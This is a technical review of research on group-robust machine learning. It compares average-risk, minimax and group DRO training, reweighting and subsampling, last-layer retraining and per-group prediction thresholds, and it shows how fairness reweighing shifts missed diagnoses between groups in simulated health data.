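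Logistic regression comes closest to meeting the solver's requirements. With this model, minimax training achieved its objective of lowering the worst group's log-loss, by more than 0.01 on average on both training and test data. Accuracy did not improve with it, which is another instance of the surrogate-loss problem. Judging by the p-values, worst-group accuracy on training data was almost the same under both methods on average, and on test data it was 0.8 points lower under minimax training.

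Singh and colleagues also made a comparison that doesn't use the minimax solver. They trained a separate model on each group and compared its accuracy on that group's training data with that of the shared average-risk model. Separate models should do at least as well in training as any shared model of the same kind. For random forests and neural networks, the worst-group accuracies were equivalent, with p-values below 0.0001. This supports the theorem better than the minimax comparison does. But the accuracies were also equivalent for linear support vector machines, with p = 0.027, so the result doesn't depend on a flexible model.

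In a further experiment, Singh and colleagues removed group membership from the inputs. They used 33 of the datasets, or 23 for neural networks, and left out decision trees. Average-risk training was still non-inferior to minimax training for all four remaining kinds of model, on both training and test accuracy. This was only a mild test, because other inputs often identified the groups in the training data anyway. For logistic regression, the evidence of non-inferiority on training data was stronger without group membership (p = 0.001) than with it (p = 0.07), which the theory gives no reason to expect.

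### Changing the depth of a tree

Logistic regression and a random forest differ in much more than capacity, so Singh and colleagues also varied the depth of a single decision tree. A tree of depth 2 applies at most two splits to each person, so if the first is on sex, only one is left. A tree of depth 8 can split on sex and then fit a tree of depth 7 to each group, so improving the fit for one group is much less likely to worsen it for the other.

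The p-values below come from equivalence tests on worst-group accuracy, apparently measured on training data.

| Maximum depth | Equivalence p |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.0075 |
| 2 | 0.14 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that their theorem is less likely to hold in practice as capacity falls. The evidence for this is weak. The p-values don't rise steadily as the trees get shallower, since the lowest is at depth 4. At depth 2, the test only failed to establish equivalence, and its p-value was below 0.5, which means that minimax training improved the worst group by less than one point on average in the sample, even with trees this small.

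The pattern could also arise without any change in the average difference. If the two methods were equal on average at all three depths, standard deviations across datasets of 3.0, 2.3 and 5.5 points would produce these p-values. The larger spread at depth 2 would mean that the choice of method matters more for particular datasets when trees are small, with the same choice helping the worst group in some datasets and hurting it in others. The average differences and their spread would be much more informative than the p-values alone.

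Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows on Trees*, reached a compatible conclusion about tree-based models. According to Singh and colleagues, they found that trees trained to minimise average risk had worst-group performance as good as or better than that of neural networks trained with methods based on distributionally robust optimisation. However, Gardner and colleagues did not compare average-risk and minimax training of the same trees, so the trees' advantage may come from their suitability for tabular data. The result is a good reason for developers to try a good tree-based model before a robust neural network, but it does less to explain why reweighting makes little difference.

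### Reweighting to raise the average accuracy of small models

Ghose and Ravindran (2019), in *Interpretability with Accurate Small Models*, provide better evidence that training weights matter most for small models, though their aim was different. They wanted models that people can read, such as a tree of depth 5 or a linear model with ten terms. Such models are often less accurate than larger ones, so they changed which examples the learning method trained on and left the method itself unchanged.

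Their method searches for the best training distribution by trial and error:

1. Choose a distribution, which eight numbers describe, that makes examples from some regions of the inputs more common and others rarer.
2. Draw a training sample from it and fit a model of the chosen size.
3. Score the model on validation data that keep the original distribution.
4. Use the scores so far to choose the next distribution, and keep the best model when the budget runs out.

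In an example with two inputs and two classes, an ordinary decision tree of depth 5 had an F1 score of 63.6%. (The F1 score combines the share of predicted positives that are right with the share of actual positives that the model finds.) A tree of the same depth scored 71.9% when the training examples were concentrated away from the edges of the input space. Ghose and Ravindran report improvements on most of the real datasets they tried, and the score more than doubled in some cases. Above a certain model size, training on the original distribution works just as well.

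Ghose and Ravindran attribute the gain to shortcuts in the learning methods. If training found the most accurate model of a given size, no other weighting could improve average accuracy on the training data. But the usual method for decision trees picks each split for its immediate benefit, and their ordinary depth-5 tree had far fewer than the 32 leaves possible. A small tree can't make up for a poor early split with later ones, as a large tree can.

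Reweighting can help a decision tree find a useful first split. In an invented example, four equal clusters of examples sit at the corners of a square, with one class on each diagonal. A tree of depth 2 can separate the classes perfectly. But a first split down the middle, in either direction, leaves the classes equally common on both sides, so it has no immediate benefit and the training method may not choose it. Doubling the weight of one corner gives the middle split a small benefit. The next two splits then separate the classes, with zero error in all four clusters.

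No group loses anything here, whereas minimax training accepts a higher average error to help the worst group. Ghose and Ravindran also weight regions of the inputs rather than groups of people, and they choose the weights by overall performance, so a small model trained their way could still be very inaccurate for a minority. Their result still matters for interpreting minimax experiments on small models. MinimaxFair and APStar fit dozens or thousands of differently weighted models, and some may be better for everyone only because their weights happened to help the learning method find a better solution. A fair comparison would give average-risk training a similar number of attempts.

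### Averages over datasets

A test on the average across datasets can miss a large gain on one of them. Suppose minimax training raised the worst group's accuracy by 10 points on one of 36 datasets and made no difference on the others. The non-inferiority test would give p = 0.007, which would appear to be good evidence for average-risk training, even though a developer training a model on that one dataset would have good reason to reweight.

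Of the 36 datasets, 24 come from American census data. They cover three prediction tasks in four states, and each set of records is used twice, once with groups defined by sex and once by race. The significance tests treat all 36 datasets as independent, which probably makes the p-values too low. The census results may also not carry over to other kinds of data, where the groups could differ more in how their inputs relate to the outcome.

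Singh and colleagues also do not compare the methods' average accuracy, so their results help us judge whether minimax training helps the worst group, but not how much it hurts everyone else. Diana and colleagues do measure that harm, but mostly on training data and only for linear models.

It is hard to tell from these experiments whether extra capacity removes the trade-off between average and worst-group error, because most of the datasets had so little trade-off. When logistic regression trained on average risk already does about as well on the worst group as it does with reweighting, a random forest has no trade-off to remove. A more direct test would start from datasets on which a linear model has a large trade-off, such as Communities and Crime. Researchers could then add terms that let the effect of each input differ by group, and measure the average and worst-group errors on new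 data at each step. Least-squares regression would suit this test well because its weighted fits are exact, so a solver failure couldn't be mistaken for a lack of improvement.

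## Neural networks that fit their training data: theory and experiments

The trade-off between average and worst-group error is often large on image and text datasets where most examples contain a misleading cue. Researchers usually train neural networks on these datasets, and many of them are interpolating models, which fit every training example exactly.

The standard tests are two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, in which each group combines a label, such as the type of bird, with a cue, such as the background. In Waterbirds, a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs of birds that researchers pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a classifier has to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770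 training faces are blond men. A classifier that uses the background to guess the bird, or a person's sex to guess the hair colour, is right for most images but often wrong for the smallest group.

### Why weights fade

An interpolating network has zero training error in every group, whatever the weights. But its log-loss never reaches zero, so training keeps changing the network, and the weights could still affect the result. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* why the effect of the weights nevertheless disappears.

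A classifier with one input and two training examples shows the mechanism. Class A has an example at x = −1 and class B has one at x = 1. The classifier's score is s(x − c), where c is the boundary between the classes and s is the steepness. An example's margin is the size of its score, counted as positive if the answer is right. It is s(1 + c) for A and s(1 − c) for B. For a large margin m, the log-loss is almost exactly e^(−m), so if B's example has weight w, training minimises

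e^(−s(1 + c)) + w e^(−s(1 − c)).

For a given steepness s, the best boundary is c = −ln(w)/(2s). A larger weight moves the boundary away from B, but the shift shrinks as s grows. Gradient descent keeps increasing s because, once both answers are right, a steeper score lowers both losses. The table gives the boundary for a weight of 9, and for a different loss, 1/m, which falls more slowly as the margin m grows.

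| Steepness s | Boundary, log-loss | Boundary, loss of 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 10 | −0.11 | −0.50 |
| 100 | −0.01 | −0.50 |

Under the log-loss, the boundary approaches zero, halfway between the examples. This is the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training examples. Wang and colleagues argue that whole-number weights can't change it because a weight of 9 is equivalent to nine copies of the example, and extra copies don't change how far the boundary is from the nearest example. Xu, Ye and Ruan prove the result for any fixed positive weights when a linear classifier can separate the classes, and extend it to some neural networks.

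The same reasoning applies to methods that adjust a class's score during training, such as Choi and Seo's. Multiplying e^(−m) by w is the same as subtracting ln(w) from the margin m, and a fixed subtraction matters less as margins grow. Wang and colleagues note that such adjustments also lose their effect without regularisation or early stopping.

Ordinary training may not reach the limit the theorem describes, because the effect of the weights can take a very long time to fade. In the example, steepness grows like the logarithm of the number of training steps, so going from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as many steps. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) trained the final layers of real networks for ten times the usual number of steps and found that the layers still hadn't reached the maximum-margin boundary.

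Minimax training has the same problem even though its weights are not fixed, because they stop changing once every group's training loss is near zero.

The remaining difference between groups is in generalisation, meaning how well the network does on new examples. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2022) shows how this difference can arise in a simulation with a linear classifier. One input almost perfectly determines the class, another is a misleading cue, and 1,200 more are noise. A classifier trained to minimise average risk relies on the cue for most examples and uses the noise to memorise the exceptions. It gets all the training examples right, but the noise is different in new examples, so it does badly on new members of the minority groups.

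### How many examples a weighted sample is worth

Weights also make estimates less precise. If losses vary equally in every group, a weighted average is as precise as an ordinary average over

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

examples, where the sums run over the examples' weights. This number is the effective sample size. With groups of 900 and 100, balancing gives each example a weight of 5/9 in the large group and 5 in the small one. The effective sample size is then 1,000² / (900 × (5/9)² + 100 × 5²) = 360.

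| | Groups of 900 and 100 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training examples | 1,000 | 4,795 | 162,770 |
| Effective size, balanced by weights | 360 | 652 | 20,161 |
| Examples left, balanced by subsampling | 200 | 224 | 5,548 |
| Smallest group | 100 | 56 | 1,387 |

If minimax training puts all the weight on the smallest group, the effective sample size falls to the size of that group. With interpolating networks, subsampling, which discards examples until the groups are equal, often works better than balancing with weights, even though its effective sample size is never larger. This is because the effect of weights can fade, while discarded examples stay out of training.

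The worst-group guarantee depends instead on the size of the smallest group, as in Diana and colleagues' bound. A simple version applies when losses lie between 0 and 1 and training chooses among M models. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model and every one of the K groups then satisfies

error on new data ≤ training error + √(ln(KM/δ) / (2n_k)),

where n_k is the number of training examples in group k. The worst-group error on new data is therefore at most the worst-group training error plus the last term for the smallest group. With two groups, 95% confidence and one model fixed in advance, that term is 4.5 points for a group of 900 and 13.6 for a group of 100. With a million models to choose from, it is 9.9 and 29.6 points. Weights can improve this guarantee only by lowering the training error, which is already zero for an interpolating model.

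For a large network, the bound is too loose to be useful. If a network has a million 32-bit parameters, ln M is about 22 million, which puts the bound far above 100%. Restricting the network during training can still reduce the gap in practice, but we can't use this bound to predict by how much.

### Group DRO and regularisation

Byrd and Lipton reported in 2019 that weights had little effect on networks trained without regularisation, which covers measures that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. According to Wang and colleagues, Byrd and Lipton also found that regularisation partly restored the effect. Later that year, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues found the same for minimax training in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

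Their group DRO algorithm updates the group weights exponentially, as MinimaxFair does, but it takes one gradient step after each update instead of refitting the network. The algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. As with Abernethy and colleagues' methods, the convergence proof covers only convex losses.

They tried two kinds of regularisation: a penalty on large parameters that was 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual, and early stopping, which ends training before the network fits every example. Each cell below gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, on new images.

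| Dataset | Regularisation | Average-risk training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | strong penalty | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% |
| CelebA | standard | 94.8% / 41.1% | 94.7% / 41.1% |
| CelebA | strong penalty | 95.8% / 37.8% | 93.5% / 86.7% |
| CelebA | early stopping | 94.6% / 25.0% | 91.8% / 88.3% |

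With standard settings, both methods reached almost 100% training accuracy in every group. Group DRO made no difference on CelebA, as the theory predicts, but on Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points. A likely explanation is that the weights affected what the network learned before its training loss vanished. Sagawa and colleagues pass over the Waterbirds result when they conclude that group DRO doesn't help without stronger regularisation.

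Regularisation helped group DRO but made average-risk training worse for the worst group. When a network can't fit every example, the rare ones are the first that average-risk training fails to fit. In the early-stopped Waterbirds network, worst-group accuracy was only 7.1% even on the training data. The reported gains of 10 to 40 points therefore need checking against a fair baseline. Sagawa and colleagues also compared the methods using the best settings for each. They included MultiNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a misleading cue in MultiNLI because they are common in contradictions.

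| Dataset | Average-risk training | Balancing | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO still raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points, while average accuracy fell by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. On the two image datasets, balancing accounted for most of the gain.

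Because the worst groups are tiny, even a small fall in average accuracy can mean many more errors added in other groups than prevented in the worst ones. Among 10,000 faces with the same mix as the CelebA training set, about 85 are blond men. Group DRO gets at least 35 more of them right than average-risk training does, but it makes about 200 more errors overall, so it makes at least 235 more errors on the other faces. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much more an error matters in a group that already has a high error rate.

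Even with a strong penalty, models generalised worse on small groups. On Waterbirds, group DRO's accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and new images for the smallest group, and by 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_k to each group's training loss before finding the group with the highest loss, where n_k is the group's number of training examples and C is chosen on validation data. The best value of C, 2, added 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, the same adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.1.

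### What happens early in training

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied why weights help a network that has not yet fitted its data. They trained a small network to recognise four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart by step 183. With weights, it learned all three distinctions by about step 70.

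They explain the order with a simplified network whose internal representation of each example can change freely. This network learns a distinction between classes with R times as many examples about √R times as fast, or roughly three times as fast when R is 10. Weighting each example by one over the square root of its class's frequency makes the speeds equal. With or without these weights, the network ends up fitting the training labels exactly, so the weights affect only the order in which it learns.

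This explains why stopping early preserves the effect, but not when to stop. The analysis uses squared error and concerns training examples, so it doesn't predict accuracy on new data. In practice, developers choose the stopping point by measuring each group's error on validation data, which gives noisy estimates for small groups.

### Balancing compared with minimax training

If most of the gain comes from giving small groups more influence early in training, weights that respond to errors may add little. Idrissi and colleagues tested this with 50 random combinations of settings for each method and five runs of each combination. They added CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which a classifier has to recognise toxic comments and can be misled by mentions of religion, race, sex or sexuality. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new data, and its last column shows how much that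 accuracy fell on average when the search excluded early stopping and strong penalties.

| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Fall without regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-risk | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 9.4 points |
| Balancing by sampling rates | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 12.0 points |
| Balancing by subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 1.5 points |
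| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 10.3 points |

Balancing by sampling rates draws examples from small groups more often, which on average has the same effect as giving their losses more weight. MultiNLI was the only dataset on which group DRO was clearly better than balancing. On the other three, the differences were within the variation between runs.

The average-risk results are far higher than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, at 79.7% instead of 47.8% on CelebA and 85.5% instead of 63.7% on Waterbirds. Group DRO's advantage over average-risk training shrinks to 7 points on CelebA and less than 2 on Waterbirds. Idrissi and colleagues selected every model for its worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. When they selected for average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of average-risk training fell by 15.6 points on average. Switching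 from average-risk training to group DRO gained only 7 points, so a developer with few group labels may do best to use them for validation.

Subsampling depended least on regularisation and was the fastest method, at 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 39 for group DRO. On Waterbirds, it did at least as well as the other methods while using only 224 of the 4,795 training images. Subsampling removes the correlation between background and bird from the training data, so the network has no misleading pattern to learn, however long it trains. But the comparison covers only worst-group accuracy, and a network trained on a twentieth of the images may well have lower average accuracy.

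Balancing has limits on MultiNLI, where the rarest groups aren't simply harder in proportion to their rarity. Hill and colleagues report that the best training mix for this dataset gives the larger groups more than an equal share. Fixed weights based on group size shift the mix in the wrong direction here, while group DRO adjusts its weights in response to errors.

More recent experiments, with less tuning, also favour weights that respond to errors. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) retrained all the layers of an image network. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to 73.8% on Waterbirds and from 39.6% to 47.0% on CelebA, while balancing by weights lowered it to 46.6% and 36.4%. All these figures are well below those of Idrissi and colleagues, which again suggests that settings matter about as much as the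 choice of method.

### Longer training and larger networks

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained networks without early stopping until their loss was close to zero. They balanced the classes and didn't use group labels. On CelebA and CivilComments, balancing by weights or sampling rates became less effective as training went on, until worst-group accuracy was no better than without balancing.

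LaBonte and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. On CelebA, balancing the classes gives each blond face 5.7 times the weight of each non-blond face. The 1,387 blond men therefore have a strong influence on the network, which can memorise them without learning what blond hair looks like on other men. A decline to the unbalanced level would also be expected if the effect of the weights were fading. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, and both could be true.

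Subsampling the classes avoided the decline, but whether it helped depended on which class contained the rare group. On CelebA, it discards only faces without blond hair, so all the blond men remain and their share rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. On Waterbirds, it discards landbirds until there are as many as waterbirds. Only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water remain, and worst-group accuracy fell. LaBonte and colleagues got better results on Waterbirds and CivilComments by first discarding examples until the larger class was two or three times the size of the smaller one, then using sampling rates to balance the rest. Worst-group accuracy reached 81.1% on Waterbirds and 77.6% on CivilComments, while plain subsampling was best on CelebA, at 74.1%.

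Balancing also changes how the size of a network affects the worst group. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that wider networks had lower worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, even though width usually improves average accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues started from networks pretrained on large general datasets and varied their size from 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With a suitable form of balancing, larger networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among those that fitted all their training data and up to 40 among those that didn't. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable form of it, increasing the size made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy.

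As networks grew past the size needed to fit every training example, worst-group accuracy kept improving on Waterbirds and CelebA but fell slightly on CivilComments. The language network did not fit all of MultiNLI at any size tested. Fitting every training example therefore doesn't by itself make a network perform badly on the worst group. These results may differ from the earlier ones because a network that has already learned useful features from other data can fit rare examples with less memorisation.

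### Losses under which weights keep their effect

Regularisation preserves the effect of weights by keeping the network from fitting its training data. Wang and colleagues found a way to preserve this effect even when the network fits the data. Because the log-loss falls exponentially as the margin m grows, they replaced it at large margins with a loss that falls like 1/m^α, where α is a positive number chosen by the developer. In the two-example classifier with α = 1, the best boundary for a weight of 9 stays at −0.5 however steep the score becomes, because the boundary depends only on the ratio of the two margins, which a steeper score does not change. Wang and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent on such a loss converges to a boundary that depends on the weights.

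The usual weights may then be too small. The analysis assumes that the common class has τ times as many examples as the rare one, and that there are far more input dimensions than examples. Each example then has its own direction in the input space, so the classifier can raise its margin almost independently of the others. With α = 1, an example's influence on the final classifier grows only as the cube root of its weight. For the rare class as a whole to have as much influence as the common one, each rare example needs a weight of about τ³. With ten times as many common examples, that is 1,000 instead of the usual 10.

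With weights near τ³, the proven upper bound on the error tends to zero in large samples if the classes are far enough apart. In the same setting, under severe imbalance, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 on balanced test data because it mostly ignores the rare class.

Wang and colleagues also tested the loss on interpolating networks, for which they have no proof. In one test, the network had to tell cats from dogs after training on ten times as many cats as dogs. In the other, they used 2% of CelebA, which left 33 blond men. On test data with equal numbers from each class or group, networks trained with the weighted version of the new loss were up to 9 points more accurate than those trained with the weighted log-loss. Raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 helped further. Training became unstable with larger exponents, so they could not use the exponent of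 3 from the theory.

As with Choi and Seo's results, the balanced test sets favour gains for the rare groups. Early stopping with the ordinary loss also restored much of the weights' effect, and a competing loss was about 2 points better on cats and dogs after extensive tuning. The results with the new loss are strong evidence that exponential losses cause the weights' effect to fade, but the new loss isn't clearly the best remedy in practice.

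### Retraining only the last layer

Another option is to return to a model with limited capacity. In last-layer retraining, developers train a whole network to minimise average risk. They then freeze everything except the final layer, a linear classifier, and refit that layer on data held out from the first stage. The method works if the network has learned to recognise both the bird and the background but the last layer relies too much on the background.

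Earlier work had reported that retraining on held-out data helped the worst group even when those data were as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues tested whether retraining has a benefit of its own by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training and held-out data, keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining gave a substantial gain only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it did harm when they were less balanced. Worst-group accuracy was about the same as for a whole network trained at the held-out data's ratio. The main practical advantage of retraining is that developers need group labels for only a small held-out set.

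With so few parameters to fit, weights keep their effect, but the best weights depend on the amount of data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked them out for two normally distributed classes and squared error. Let π be the rare class's share and δ the number of features divided by the number of retraining examples. If δ is below 2π, the two classes have equal error when each rare example has weight

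(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) × δ/(2π − δ).

The first term is the usual balancing weight. The second corrects for the classifier fitting the rare examples it was trained on better than new ones, and it vanishes as the data grow. If there are more features per example than the condition allows, the rare class has the higher error whatever the weight.

In one of their examples, the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five retraining examples per feature. Their equations give these errors on new data.

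| Retraining | Error, rare class | Error, common class | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 9.4% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Balancing, weight 4 | 5.6% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Minimax, weight 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Balancing by subsampling | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The weight of 7 lowers the worst error by only about 0.1 points and raises the average error by 1.1, although Stromberg and colleagues describe it as strongly outperforming balancing. Balancing offers a much better trade-off, lowering the worst error by 3.8 points while raising the average by 1.2. The heavier weight moves the boundary in the rare class's favour, but it also makes the fitted classifier noisier, which cancels nearly all the benefit.

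Subsampling discards 60% of the data here and leaves the rare class with almost the same error as it has without any correction. Idrissi and colleagues found the opposite for whole networks. The effective sample size is a better guide when the model has too few parameters to fit every example, because weights then work as intended and discarding data only removes information.

On real images, the corrected weights helped when the retraining set was very small. Stromberg and colleagues retrained the last layer on as few as 20 images to recognise straight hair in CelebA or to tell aeroplanes from trucks. They had to estimate how many features mattered, because the last layer had hundreds of features but two or three captured 99% of the variation. With 1,000 CelebA images, the correction was tiny and the formula no longer predicted the best weight accurately.

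### Limiting the weights in language models

Large language models pose a similar problem when developers fine-tune them on small specialised datasets. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters to label sentences in messages between patients and clinicians. The training set had 1,268 sentences, and the groups were nine types of communication, such as giving information or sharing a decision. The researchers froze the original parameters and trained only small added matrices, which limits how much the model can change.

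Standard group DRO lowered the F1 score for these types by an average of 1.9 points on the three smaller models. A training batch may contain few or no examples of a rare type, so the group losses that set the weights were noisy. Raising one group's weight also lowers the other groups' weights, even if those groups still need them.

Fodeh and colleagues changed the update in three ways: they averaged each group's loss over many batches, gave extra weight only to groups that stayed difficult, and capped that extra weight without reducing the weight of other groups. Average F1 over the types and their subtypes was 1.1 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.2 points higher than with standard group DRO. Average validation loss per group was 21% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, and the loss fell in 70 of 72 combinations of model and group.

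Almost every group improved, so the gains didn't come mainly from making other groups worse. The method seems to have improved training overall, perhaps by reducing overfitting. Log-loss can also fall because a model assigns less extreme probabilities to its wrong answers, so the smaller F1 gains are a better guide to how much errors fell than the 21% drop in log-loss.

### Reliable prediction sets without retraining

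For some uses, developers can help the worst group without changing the model. A classifier can return a prediction set, a list of labels meant to include the right one at a stated rate such as 90%, instead of a single label. The developer gives each label a score that increases as the network's probability for that label decreases, and includes every label whose score is below a threshold. The developer chooses the threshold so that the prediction sets include the right label for 90% of held-out examples.

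A single threshold can produce prediction sets that omit the right label far more often for a small group than overall. In one of Octadion and colleagues' Waterbirds tests, prediction sets from an average-risk model contained the right label for 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. That group made up 2.5% of the held-out images, so its low coverage reduced the overall rate by only about one point.

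Octadion and colleagues compared a shared threshold with a separate one for each group. The developer can use separate thresholds without knowing a new bird's label. For a bird on land, the label "waterbird" has to pass the threshold for waterbirds on land, and "landbird" the one for landbirds on land. With separate thresholds, the average-risk model's sets contained the right label for 85% of the worst group. Across eight combinations of dataset and network, the choice of training method changed this rate by up to 36 percentage points under a shared threshold but by at most 2.4 under separate ones.

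The improvement comes from returning more labels. In the same Waterbirds test, the average set for the worst group grew from 1.08 to 1.28 labels. There are only two labels, so at least 28% of that group's sets contained both, and such a set is always right but doesn't identify the bird. Separate thresholds show the model's uncertainty without making it better at telling the birds apart. With separate thresholds, the best robust training method gave the worst group smaller sets than average-risk training did in five of the six combinations that allowed a comparison, although the evidence was too weak to rank the methods.

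## Simulated patients and health records: who bears the cost

Reweighting can leave average accuracy unchanged and still move errors from one group to another. In medicine, the result may be that a model misses more illness in one group and less in another. Many clinical studies use weights that don't respond to errors at all. Kamiran and Calders published the method in 2012 under the name reweighing. Their weights make group membership and outcome statistically independent in the training data, so that a model trained on them is less likely to favour one group. A person in group s with outcome c gets the weight

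P(S = s) × P(C = c) / P(S = s and C = c).

The numerator is how common the combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 people are in group A, where 13.5% have an illness, and the other 8,000 are in group B, where 10% do.

| Group and outcome | People | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
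| A, ill | 270 | 214 | 0.79 |
| A, healthy | 1,730 | 1,786 | 1.03 |
| B, ill | 800 | 856 | 1.07 |
| B, healthy | 7,200 | 7,144 | 0.99 |

After weighting, 10.7% of each group appears to be ill. Each group's total weight still equals its size, so the smaller group gains no influence overall. Minimax training instead raises the total weight of the group with the highest error and treats that group's ill and healthy members alike.

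The two kinds of weights can therefore have different effects on the same model. Suppose that a logistic regression includes group membership and matches the way outcomes really arise. With enough data, average-risk training already gives the best model for each group, and minimax weights leave it unchanged. Independence weights do change it, because they alter the apparent rate of illness within each group. As Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, explain, they shift the predicted log-odds for group s by

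logit P(ill) − logit P(ill | S = s),

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The shift is −0.26 for group A and +0.08 for group B. If the model flags everyone whose predicted risk is above 50%, a member of group A now needs a real risk of about 57% to be flagged, and a member of group B about 48%.

### Six simulated populations

Ionescu and colleagues tested how these shifts affect each group. They simulated people whose risk depended on their group and on three other inputs unrelated to the group. Group A made up 20% or 50% of the population, and its rate of illness was 7%, 10% or 13.5%, while group B's was always 10%. For each of the six combinations, they ran 3,000 simulations of 10,000 people. In each simulation, they trained models with and without weights on 7,000 people and tested them on the other 3,000.

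When both groups had the same rate of illness, the weights changed their miss rates by 0.1 percentage points or less. The miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of ill people whom the model doesn't flag. When the rates of illness differed, the weights lowered the miss rate in the group with less illness and raised it in the group with more. The table gives the logistic regression results for the group with more illness.

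| Group's share of population | Rate of illness, this group | Rate of illness, other group | Change in miss rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.5% | 10% | +6.1 points | 82 |
| 50% | 13.5% | 10% | +3.6 points | 48 |
| 50% | 10% | 7% | +5.3 points | 53 |
| 80% | 10% | 7% | +2.0 points | 20 |

When there are two groups, reweighting harms the smaller one more, because the weights pull both groups towards the overall rate of illness, which is closer to the larger group's rate.

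In the first row, the miss rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8% in group A and fell from about 41% to 39% in group B. The gap between the groups shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, but about three-quarters of that reduction came from missing more people in group A. Clinical studies that report only gaps can hide this. The review *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, for example, summarizes one study of health care costs with only an average unfairness score, which reweighing halved from 0.12 to 0.06. That score doesn't show whether one group's predictions improved or the other's got worse.

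The reported rates imply roughly these numbers of errors in a population of 10,000.

| | A, no weights | A, weighted | B, no weights | B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people missed | 83 | 99 | 328 | 311 |
| Healthy people flagged | 65 | 51 | 210 | 227 |
| All errors | 148 | 150 | 538 | 538 |

Group A had fewer false alarms but more missed illness, and group B had the reverse. The total number of errors hardly changed in either group, so neither overall accuracy nor each group's own accuracy shows the shift. Ionescu and colleagues found that overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every classifier in every condition.

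The weighted model is not clearly worse. It missed 16 more ill people in group A but 17 fewer in group B, which is four times as large. It also had a lower highest miss rate, so someone who wanted to minimise that figure would prefer it. But illness is more common in group A, and although weighting made the miss rates more equal, it widened the gap in missed cases per 10,000 members of each group. Before weighting, the model missed 414 ill people per 10,000 in group A and 410 in group B. Afterwards it missed 497 in A and 389 in B.

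Using a more flexible model did not prevent this, because it can learn the altered rates of illness just as well as a simple one. The miss rate for the 20% group with more illness rose under all six classifiers: by 6.1 and 6.2 points for two versions of logistic regression, 5.8 for a neural network, 5.0 for a random forest, 4.5 for a decision tree and 3.9 for gradient-boosted trees. The increases were smaller for the tree-based models partly because their miss rates differed less between groups to begin with.

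For the decision tree, weighting widened the gap between the two groups' miss rates from 0.3 to 4.3 points, with group A now missed more often. Weighting also widened a gap between real patients in *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models*. Before weighting by language, accuracy for patients who didn't speak English was 0.96 times that for the comparison group, and afterwards it was 1.30 times. Weighting by neighbourhood deprivation made the models less fair by race.

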